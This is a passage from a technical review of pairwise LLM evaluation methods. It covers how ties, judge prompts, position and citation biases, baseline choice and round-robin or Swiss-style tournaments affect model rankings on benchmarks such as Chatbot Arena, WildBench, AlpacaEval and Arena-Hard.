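Yet the treatment of ties hardly changed the ranking. Kendall's τ between the rankings from any two of the 30 models was at least 0.96, so any two rankings differed in the order of at most about 2% of the pairs of language models, or about 165 of 8,256. The top ranks were stable, and most changes were lower down. Allowing for correlations between language models' performances changed the order more than the tie parameters did. The results probably differ from those for X, Y and Z because their shares of ties range from 4% to 55%. On Chatbot Arena, each language model faces many opponents and a broad mix of queries, which should make the shares more alike.

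### Do closely matched systems tie more often?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a clearer link between ties and how closely matched two models are. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes on Chatbot Arena, the median share of ties was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% among those pairs in which the favourite won no more than 60% of decided votes. The correlation between a pair's share of ties and the favourite's margin was −0.575.

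Lee's analysis covers more lopsided pairs than Tang and colleagues' does, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. In Lee's main analysis, the favourite in the median pair won 82% of decided votes. In Tang and colleagues' text battles, the model with the higher Bradley–Terry rating won only about 61% of decided battles. If equal systems draw 35% of the time, the Davidson model predicts draws in 34% of battles when the favourite wins 61% of decided battles, and in 29% when the favourite wins 82%. The nearly flat pattern that Tang and colleagues found is therefore roughly what a model based on closeness would predict for such evenly matched systems.

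In Lee's figures, the tie rate falls more steeply as the margin grows than the Davidson model predicts. Starting from 21% for equal systems, the model predicts 17% at the median pair's margin, but Lee reports 11.4%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because Lee's main analysis contains only 34 pairs, six of them close, and the analysis of ties seems to use a somewhat different set. The tenth-percentile margin is 13.3 points above an even split in the tie analysis, compared with 8.2 in the main results.

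The two studies suggest that ties are less common when one system is much stronger than the other, and that whether closely matched systems tie depends more on the query. Most neighbours on a leaderboard are closely matched, so a tie between them is weak evidence of how equal they are.

Lee also compared three ways of scoring ties: dropping them, giving half a vote to each side, and counting them all against one side. The tenth-percentile margin fell from 13.3 points with ties dropped to 10.5 with half votes and 9.3 with ties counted against one side. For a pair with 21% ties, the half-credit formula gives the same fall from 13.3 to 10.5.

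From these margins, Lee calculates that the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference rises from 186 to 300 and then 385. The figure of 300 is too high for half credit, because the calculation accounts for the smaller margin but not for the smaller variation in scores when many votes are worth exactly one half. When two systems are closely matched and 21% of votes are ties, half credit needs about 236 votes, which is also about how many an evaluator needs to collect 186 decided ones.

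### When both answers are bad

Chatbot Arena also lets visitors vote that both answers are bad. Evaluators often count this as a tie, which treats two failures the same as two equally good answers. That may be acceptable for deciding which system is stronger, since neither result favours one side. It is harder to justify when the score counts wins or ties, because a system earns full credit for failing alongside the baseline. If all of Z's 55 ties were of this kind, Z would score 85 while giving a good answer on at most 45 prompts.

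Differences in how researchers handle "both bad" votes could explain part of the gap between the 20.4% of ties in Ameli and colleagues' data and the 30–40% in Tang and colleagues'. If visitors mostly chose "both bad" on hard queries, draws should become more common at the top of the difficulty scale as well as at the bottom. Tang and colleagues found an increase only at the bottom, though GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings may not match how hard the queries were for the models.

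Recording the two kinds of vote separately avoids the problem. The public data from BigCodeArena, a site where people compare programs written by language models, do this. Lee, however, discarded both kinds before calculating margins from those data. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe an arena for agents that operate a computer, where a judge can choose a winner, declare a tie, reject both results as unacceptable or abstain. With these options, an evaluator can apply any of the tie rules and still report how often both systems failed.

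## How evaluation rules create ties: WildBench and a citation test

Besides recording conflicting verdicts as ties, an evaluator can turn narrow wins into ties. WildBench, a 2024 benchmark, did this to counter its judge's preference for long answers.

### WildBench's length margin

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng et al., 2024) uses 1,024 difficult tasks selected from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of three baselines: GPT-4 Turbo itself, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. For each task, the judge worked through a checklist of five to ten questions and then chose one of five verdicts, instructed to use ties "sparingly". A model earned 1 point for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 for a worse one. The final score averaged these points over the tasks and baselines. On a scale from −100 to 100, Claude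 3 Opus scored −20.4 against GPT-4 Turbo, 34.3 against Haiku and 46.3 against Llama-2, for an average of 20.1.

The length rule changes a slight win to a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. It doesn't affect clear wins. Suppose a model has 20 clear wins, 30 slight wins, 10 ties, 25 slight losses and 15 clear losses on 100 tasks, which gives it a score of 7.5. If 12 of its slight wins exceed the margin and none of its slight losses do, the rule raises the number of ties to 22 and lowers the score to 1.5. The rule doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it also cancels slight wins that a longer answer earned by including a step the other left out.

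Lin and colleagues tried margins of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, and no rule. They chose 500, about a sixth of the length of a typical Llama-3-70B answer, because it gave the highest correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ratings. Across 14 models, the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, rose only slightly, from 0.973 without the rule to 0.976 with it. Among the top six models, it stayed at 0.984. With GPT-4 Turbo as the only baseline, the top-six correlation rose from 0.974 to 0.992, but with Haiku as the only baseline, it fell from 0.985 to 0.973.

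The ranking hardly changed either. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.912 both with and without the rule, so four of the 91 pairs of models were in the opposite order from the human ranking in each case. They were not exactly the same four pairs, because the Spearman correlation fell slightly, from 0.978 to 0.974. At least one pair must have moved into agreement with the human ranking and an equal number out of it, so the rule reversed between two and eight pairs.

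### Ties from small score gaps

WildBench's leaderboard later added Elo ratings based on a different tie rule. Judging every pair among 50 models would have cost about $18,000, so the developers reused scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 Turbo had given to individual answers, at a total cost of $250. *WB-Elo Computation* explains that a model won a task only if its score was at least three points higher than its opponent's, and any smaller gap counted as a tie.

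The developers wanted to filter out noise, but three points is a wide margin on this scale. An answer scoring 7, which is good, ties with one scoring 5, which has problems such as factual errors. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how efficiently their code runs, instead bases its margin on measured noise. Two programs tie when their difference in running time, energy or memory use is smaller than the uncertainty in that difference.

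Scores can also tie without any margin because a judge uses few distinct values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, with ties still allowed, it declared a tie on only 3.9%.

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the dataset's reference ratings favoured one. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, it chose a side 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference ratings were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. The judge could therefore detect differences between many of the answers it had scored as equal.

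### Telling judges to ignore citations

Prompt wording also affects how often a judge declares a tie. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges declared no ties on 1,000 items when the prompt forced a choice, but declared ties on 82–94% of the same items under another prompt. Judges can declare more ties when they return a label without an explanation.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen studied prompts meant to stop judges from rewarding citations. They first tested for the bias on 200 pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with added source labels and citation markers 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. GPT-5.5 almost always rejected answers lengthened with plain padding, so length did not cause its preference.

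The researchers then wrote five prompts of increasing strictness:

| Level | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| L0 | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good |
| L1 | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited |
| L2 | Ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information |
| L3 | Judge correctness first; if both answers are correct, use complete support or specific reasoning to decide |
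| L4 | If both answers reach the same correct conclusion, call a tie, even if their support or reasoning differs |

The main test used 100 pairs of answers based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Both answers in each pair were correct, but the one without citations gave all the supporting evidence, while the cited one omitted or weakened a step. For example, one question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles had settled. Both answers said Coahuila, Mexico, and gave evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but the cited answer didn't show that the group was connected to the Black Seminoles.

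Two graduate students compared the answers without knowing which was meant to be better. They agreed on every pair, preferring the plain answer on 91 and calling the other nine ties. Five judges then saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they chose the better-supported answer, with a final column for a two-step method that the researchers also tested:

| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | Two-step method |
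|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 96.5% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. No judge chose the weaker answer more than 2% of the time at any level.

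GPT-5.5 fell to 2.0% at L4 because the prompt required a tie on these pairs, not because it failed to see the difference. The L3 results are more informative because that prompt told judges to reward complete support. Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons at L3, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5.

Claude's ties also matched the students' ties only slightly more often than expected by chance. At L3, Claude tied 42 of the 100 pairs, a count that apparently includes any pair it tied in at least one order. The students had called a tie on five of those 42, and about four would be expected by chance.

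The loss varied with the task as well as the judge. In a second set of 50 pairs, about company finances, both answers gave the right figure but one skipped a step in the calculation. At L3, DeepSeek chose the fuller answer 46% of the time and Claude chose it 94% of the time. With a reworded L3 prompt, Claude chose it 91% of the time and called no ties. When the prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude called a tie every time.

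Testing a prompt only on pairs of right and wrong answers would not reveal this problem, because the three commercial judges still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time.

### Three meanings of a tie

Zhao and colleagues interpret a tie according to the two answers being compared. A tie is correct if the answers have the same content, and it reflects reasonable uncertainty if people also struggle to choose between them. If people agree that one answer is better, a tie loses information.

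Another 100 pairs tested uncertain cases, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific than the cited one. At least one of the two students called a tie on 96 of these pairs. With the L0 prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time and called a tie 32.2% of the time. With the L2 prompt, it called a tie 99.5% of the time, much closer to the students' judgments.

More ties can therefore mean that a prompt has made a judge better or worse. At L3, Claude declared ties in 98.5% of the uncertain comparisons, as it should, but also in more than a quarter of the comparisons with a clear difference. An overall tie rate would combine the correct ties with the mistaken ones.

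### Removing the citations before judging

The two-step method, called TRACE, removes the citations instead of asking the judge to ignore them. In the first call, a model converts both answers into records with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. In the second call, the judge compares only these records.

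All five judges then chose the better-supported answer at least 96.5% of the time, and the three commercial judges tied every time on the HotpotQA pairs with identical content. The method therefore removed the citation bias while still detecting real differences. But the first call already notes which answer lacks support, so it may do much of the judging. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the contributions of the two steps.

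TRACE used about four times as many tokens as a single judgment and cost five to six times as much, or roughly $19–22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5 prices. It improved GPT-5.5's results little on these pairs, because with a single L3 prompt GPT-5.5 already chose correctly in 99% of cases with a real difference and declared a tie in 99% of uncertain cases. Claude and DeepSeek improved much more with TRACE.

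### Effect on a ranking of four workflows

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the citation bias could change a ranking. They compared four workflows on 200 HotpotQA questions. One gave only an answer, two gave full support, one with citations and one without, and the fourth gave partial support with citations. Each judge compared all six pairs of workflows in both orders, and a tie counted as half a win.

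| Judge and method | Answer only | Full support, plain | Full support, cited | Partial support, cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, L0 | 19.4 | 66.6 | 98.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5, TRACE | 2.6 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, L0 | 2.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, TRACE | 2.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, L0 | 1.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, TRACE | 2.0 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 34.9 |

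With GPT-5.5 as judge, TRACE almost eliminated a gap of 31.5 points between the two fully supported workflows. GPT-5.5 had preferred the cited version in 371 of their 400 direct comparisons and declared 29 ties, but with TRACE it declared ties in all 400. Both workflows then scored almost exactly 83.3, the score that two equal workflows would each get if they always beat the other two.

The rank order changed less. The bottom two workflows swapped places under GPT-5.5, the only reversal among the six pairs, and no pair clearly reversed under Claude or DeepSeek.

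### Giving two models the same random draws

How models generate answers can also affect the number of ties. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so two identical models can give different answers to the same prompt, and one may win by luck. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduced this luck by giving both models the same random draws. Models that assign the same probabilities to the next token then pick the same one. This changes which answers are compared with each other, but not how often either model produces a given answer.

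Suppose model A gives a good answer to a prompt 60% of the time and model B 50% of the time, and two answers of the same quality tie. With separate draws, A wins 30% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties 50%. With shared draws, whenever B's answer is good, A's is too, so A wins 10%, loses none and ties 90%. The tie rule determines how much this matters:

| Draws | Wins only | Half credit | Ties dropped |
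|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| Shared | 10% | 55% | 100% |

Counting each tie as half a win gives A the same score in both cases, because its wins still exceed its losses by 10 points. Dropping ties turns that 10-point lead into a perfect score.

In the experiment, GPT-4o judged six models' answers to 500 Chatbot Arena questions. Three were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered every question ten times. Shared draws increased the number of ties between the 8-bit compressed version and the original by 24%. Against the other two compressed versions, its ties rose by 11% and 15%.

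Benz and colleagues counted only wins. With separate draws, the original model and its 8-bit version had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, so they shared first place. With shared draws, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. The other four models kept their places. There were more ties with shared draws, but the ranking was clearer, as one would expect if sharing draws had removed some lucky wins and losses.

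Benz and colleagues also constructed an example in which shared draws change the order of three models. Each answers two prompts, with these chances of giving the preferred answer:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| M2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| M3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

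M1 moves from last to first, although under either method it gives the preferred answer 70% of the time on average, slightly more often than the other models. The reversal depends on counting only wins. If ties earned half credit, the ranking would be M1, M3, M2 with either kind of draw. With half credit, the kind of draw doesn't affect the ranking when answers are simply good or bad, but it can when preferences are finer. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that what a pairwise judge measures can depend on how the random draws are paired.

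### When a tie records equality

A tie is good evidence of equality when the same procedure can detect known differences. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages of known relevance to a search query, in both orders. Gemma chose the better passage in both orders on 50% of pairs and the worse one on 6%. The remaining 44% were ties because its choice changed with the order. Most judges rarely preferred the worse passage in both orders, but they often failed to identify the better one, so their ties were weak evidence that two passages were equally relevant.

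The votes behind a tie can show what caused it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) pooled four verdicts on each pair, using two prompts, each with the responses in both orders. At one temperature setting, Gemma produced 240 two-to-two ties. In 232 of them, it chose the same position all four times, so position bias caused the tie.

Uninformative ties distort a ranking most when they hide one system's strength. Suppose two systems and their baseline answer 100 questions. System P reaches the same correct conclusions as the baseline but supports them better on 60 questions. System Q corrects ten of the baseline's mistakes and otherwise matches it. If ties earn half credit, a judge that recognises both kinds of improvement gives P 80% and Q 55%. Under the L4 rule, P's 60 wins become ties and its score falls to 50%, while Q stays at 55% and ranks first.

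## Changing the baseline on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks models by comparing each one with a single baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which assumes that another baseline would produce much the same order. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing 20 models with one another on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, then using each model in turn as the baseline. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge every pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities into one preference. They also tried a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a few groups of models.

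### Twenty baselines, twenty rankings

Only four of the 20 models kept the same rank under every baseline. On average, two of the 20 rankings put 61% of the models, or about 12, in the same position.

Counting exact positions makes the rankings look less stable than they are. If one model moves from tenth place to third, the seven models it passes each drop a place, so only 60% of the 20 models keep their position. Yet only seven of the 190 pairs change order, and Kendall's τ is 0.93. Four swaps between neighbours would also move eight models but reverse only four pairs. Some of these models were nearly equal. In the paper's final ratings, Mistral Large and Llama-3-8B both have 1110 Elo points and Mistral Medium has 1109. A one-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 50.1%.

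No three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates, but the win rates did not quite fit a single scale of strength. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo should also have scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 0.72. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo therefore finishes four percentage points ahead of GPT-4o, even though neither model leads in their direct comparisons.

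On its own, this case is weak evidence. If the three win rates had independent sampling errors, the discrepancy would be about 1.5 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because all three comparisons use the same prompts and answers.

### How rankings can differ without a cycle

Suppose a judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt, but the best system varies from prompt to prompt. On 60 of 100 prompts the judge ranks the answers A, B, C. On another 20 it ranks them B, C, A, and on the last 20 C, A, B. Each row of the table shows the win rates against one baseline, with the baseline itself at 50:

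| Baseline | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 40 | A, C, B |
| B | 80 | 50 | 20 | A, B, C |
| C | 60 | 80 | 50 | B, A, C |

A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so there is no cycle, but the three baselines still give three different rankings. When A is the baseline, C ranks above B because C beats A more often than B does, even though B beats C on most prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's 80% win rate against B and B's 80% against C would imply that A beats C 94% of the time, but the actual figure is 60%.

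A ranking can change with the baseline even when the judge is consistent, because systems differ in what they do well. Adding more prompts of the same kinds would not make the rankings agree.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives a similar explanation for inconsistent choices by language models. Seven open models chose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. In nearly all cases, a single ordering with random noise could not explain how inconsistent the choices were, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. A mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent, often predicted the choices better. The orderings varied between repeated choices, whereas in the example they vary between prompts, and none of the tasks involved ranking language models. The results make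 a mixture of orderings plausible on AlpacaEval but don't show that one exists there.

### Hard and soft non-transitivity

Judges also contradict themselves on single prompts, and Xu and colleagues measured this in two ways. One of them was to count the prompts with hard non-transitivity, where the judge's preferences among three answers fit no ordering. For this count, they treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

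If models A, B and C are compared in pairs, and each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss, there are 27 possible sets of results. Fourteen of them fit no ranking, even one that allows ties. Two of the 14 are cycles, and the other 12 include at least one tie. For example, A may tie with B and B with C, but A beats C. This pattern can arise when a judge notices only differences above some threshold, and *TrustJudge* (2025) defines it separately from cycles.

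Soft non-transitivity means that the strengths of the preferences do not fit one scale. If p is the judge's preference for the first answer in each pair, a single scale requires

ln(p_AC / (1 − p_AC)) = ln(p_AB / (1 − p_AB)) + ln(p_BC / (1 − p_BC))

If the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, and B to C with probability 0.9, it should prefer A to C with probability 0.99. A preference of 0.6 would keep the order A, B, C but be much weaker than predicted. Xu and colleagues predicted each preference from the other two and measured how far it was from the observed one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. They then averaged the divergence over the three pairs.

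The table gives the share of prompts with hard non-transitivity for four groups of three models, both with the tie rule and without it:

| Models | Gaps in strength | GPT-4 Turbo judge, tie rule | GPT-4 Turbo judge, no tie rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo judge, tie rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo judge, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
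| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 | Both small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

### Similar systems, a weak judge and position bias

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, hard non-transitivity was about twice as common among three similar models as among three clearly different ones. Across all groups of three from the 20 models, both measures of non-transitivity were highest when the models' win rates were closest.

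GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences contradicted each other on more than a fifth of prompts in every group, however far apart the models were. Without the tie rule, though, it did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. Its preferences often reversed when the answers were swapped, so averaging the two orders left many scores close to 0.5, which the rule counts as ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences reflected fixed biases, such as favoring long answers, which would produce a consistent ordering for the wrong reasons. The soft measure, which does not use the tie rule, was still about twice as high for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at roughly 0.26 against 0.11–0.14.

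Position bias explains much of the hard non-transitivity under GPT-4 Turbo. In the group of three similar models, there were 217 prompts where the order of the answers did not affect which model the judge preferred in any pair, and only one of these prompts was non-transitive. Among the other 588 prompts, 67 were non-transitive. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and that the judge may also apply shifting criteria to similar answers. One prompt in 217 is weak evidence for shifting criteria. The comparison may also overstate the effect of position bias, since order probably matters least where the answers differ most.

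Judging the answers in both orders, rather than once in random order, reduced non-transitive cases by between 17% and 44% for GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger judge. The reduction was smallest among the three similar models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging both orders slightly increased non-transitive cases because averaging created so many ties.

Changes to the prompt helped less. On the three similar models, asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning first made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of non-transitive prompts from 68 to 153. When it could also declare ties, the count under the tie rule was similar, at 144. Without the rule, the option to tie raised the count from 47 to 92, so it mainly added contradictions involving ties.

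Giving the judge a checklist of criteria, without asking for reasoning, reduced the count only from 68 to 64. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that a judge produced fewer cycles when it assessed each checklist item separately than when it gave one overall verdict, though some cycles remained.

Repeated judging also helps explain why no cycle appeared between whole models. When Xu and colleagues kept only one of the four verdicts on each pair of answers, chosen at random, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. These three models were within 12 Elo points of one another in the full results, which means expected win rates of no more than 51.7%, so a little extra noise was enough to create a cycle.

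### Results with newer judges

Newer judges can be less consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found that GPT-4o's preferences formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The researchers calculated the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ordering, with ties allowed. When six different models wrote the answers, this number was 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for GPT-5-Chat. When one model wrote all six, the answers were more alike and the numbers rose to 4.1 and 6.7.

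Most of these changes would only fix verdicts that conflict between the two answer orders. On the similar answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question. Each conflict requires at least one change, which leaves at most about 0.3 of the 4.1 changes for other contradictions. For GPT-5-Chat, at most about 0.2 changes are left. Some of the conflicts may be ordinary variation between runs, but position bias looks like a bigger problem than cycles, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo.

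Cycles between whole models remain rare. *HumorRank* (2026) compared nine models' jokes in a full round robin on two benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as judges. It found no cycle among groups of models in which every pair had a clear winner.

The baseline still matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the baseline, and compared these rankings with one from a full round robin. They used five open judges, all released after the two that Xu and colleagues used. At most five of the 231 model pairs were ordered differently than in the round robin with the best baseline for each judge, and between 18 and 27 were with the worst. Baselines of middling strength generally matched the round robin best.

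### Replacing the baseline with a round robin

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every system with every other in a round robin and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results, so that no single opponent determines the ranking. In the invented example, the average win rates are 70% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C, which gives the order A, B, C.

The result still depends on which systems take part. If three exact copies of C joined the example, B's average would rise to 68% and A's would fall to 64%, putting B first. A round robin averages results across baselines even when they rank the systems differently, so a pool with many similar models can favour whichever system does well against them.

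To test the method, Xu and colleagues compared four rankings of the 20 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes:

| Method | Kendall agreement with Chatbot Arena | Pairs ordered differently, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, fixed baseline | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 86.3% | 13 |

The gain from the round robin is small. The published ranks show that it reversed the order of seven pairs of models in the raw AlpacaEval ranking, six towards the human order and one away from it. The models in each pair were within 1.3 points of each other on AlpacaEval, too close for 805 prompts to separate reliably. The round robin also used four verdicts for each pair of answers, while AlpacaEval uses one, with the answers in random order, so some of the improvement may come from more careful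 judging.

Length control, which estimates win rates as if answers were equally long, made a much larger difference. It reversed 24 pairs in the fixed-baseline ranking and brought that ranking 18 pairs closer to the human one. But the human ranking was a version of Chatbot Arena adjusted for length and formatting, so the comparison favours any method that also adjusts for length. Length control would probably have helped less if the human ranking had used unadjusted votes. This objection applies less to the round robin's gain, because that gain appears both with and without length control.

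The round robin's method of counting preferences made little difference. Treating the judge's probabilities as fractional wins gave the best agreement. Converting them to whole wins and losses misordered two more pairs, and adding the tie rule misordered one more.

### A cheaper tournament

Adding a model to a round robin of 20 requires comparing it with all 20, whereas a fixed baseline requires one comparison. Xu and colleagues propose a compromise based on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results:

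1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen ranked model on every prompt.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the new model's strength.
3. Compare it next with the closest model in strength that it has not yet met, then update the estimates.
4. Stop after about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

A 21st model would therefore need five opponents instead of 20. Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings with the Swiss-style tournament, compared with 190 for a round robin and 19 for a fixed baseline. In trials on random subsets of the models, without length control, the Swiss-style tournament agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round robin did, and both agreed with it better than AlpacaEval did. The subsets all came from the same 20 models, so these trials do not show how well the method would work on a different set.

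### Repairing or removing contradictions

An evaluator could instead look for the ranking that overrides the fewest verdicts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tried this with eight summarisation systems and four judges. When the judges compared summaries for coherence, cycles made up 0.8–4.1% of all groups of three systems, although up to half of the documents had at least one. Compared with ranking by plain win rate, this method matched human ratings on one more of the 28 system pairs for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two. The Bradley–Terry model agreed with the human ratings exactly as well as plain win rate did for all four judges.

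Huang and colleagues had somewhat better results by discarding the most contradictory prompts. When GPT-5 judged answers to MT-Bench questions and their paraphrases, prompts with more contradictions tended to give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's human rankings. Ranking with only the most consistent half of the prompts raised the average Spearman correlation with the human rankings from about 0.86 to 0.89. The correlation rose in five of the eight subject areas, including writing and coding, but fell in the humanities.

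## Strong, middling and weak baselines on Arena-Hard

Most benchmarks still use a single baseline, often a strong one. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, described GPT-4-0314 as a "strong baseline model" when choosing it as the baseline for Arena-Hard v0.1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this practice on Arena-Hard v2.0 and found that the strongest model made the worst baseline.

### Twenty-two baselines from one set of verdicts

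The study compared every pair of 22 models under each of five judges, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. To see what ranking each baseline would have given, the researchers kept only the comparisons that involved it. The 22 rankings under each judge therefore draw on the same set of answers and verdicts, and differ only in which verdicts they use.

The number of comparisons implies that each pair was judged only once per prompt, whereas in Arena-Hard each pair is judged in both orders. Position bias may therefore have affected some results. The rankings also counted only wins, ties and losses, not the strength of each preference.

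The researchers compared each ranking with the judge's round-robin ranking and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025. The table shows seven of the 22 baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The published values of τ for the human ranking fit 210 pairs of models rather than 231, so that comparison probably covered only 21 models instead of 22.

| Baseline | τ with round robin | Pairs reversed, of 231 | τ with human ranking | Pairs reversed, of 210 |
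|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | 5 | .514 | 51 |
| o3-mini | .948 | 6 | .486 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .905 | 11 | .543 | 48 |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | 11 | .581 | 44 |
| Qwen3 235B | .844 | 18 | .571 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | 20 | .448 | 58 |
| o3 | .818 | 21 | .324 | 71 |

Agreement with the round-robin ranking is highest when the baseline is a middling model, and falls as the baseline gets stronger or weaker. Using o3, the top model in the round robin, as the baseline gave the worst ranking under all five judges, measured against either the round-robin or the human ranking.

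Results for weak baselines are less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was the second-worst baseline with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, but it reversed only nine pairs with GPT-OSS 120B as judge. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 older models, the weakest baseline, Falcon 40B, reversed the most pairs, 11 of 55. Mixtral 8x22B reversed one, and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably AlpacaEval's own baseline, reversed six.

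An earlier study, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used each of 18 models as the baseline. With most strong judges, agreement with Chatbot Arena fell as the baseline's human rating rose. But a fairly strong baseline did little harm. When GPT-4 Turbo judged responses to Arena-Hard prompts, a full round robin ordered 12 of 153 model pairs differently from the human ranking, and using GPT-4-0314 as the only baseline raised this to 14.

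### Why an extreme baseline wastes prompts

When an evaluator compares systems A and B with the same baseline, a prompt helps to rank them only if they receive different verdicts. A prompt on which a much stronger baseline beats both doesn't show which is better, and neither does one on which both beat a very weak baseline.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call these prompts informative. A baseline's informativeness is the share of informative cases over all prompts and all pairs of systems:

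informativeness = (1/N) × Σ (pairs with different verdicts on prompt i / all pairs)

where N is the number of prompts and the sum runs over all of them. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, informativeness ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3-mini. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

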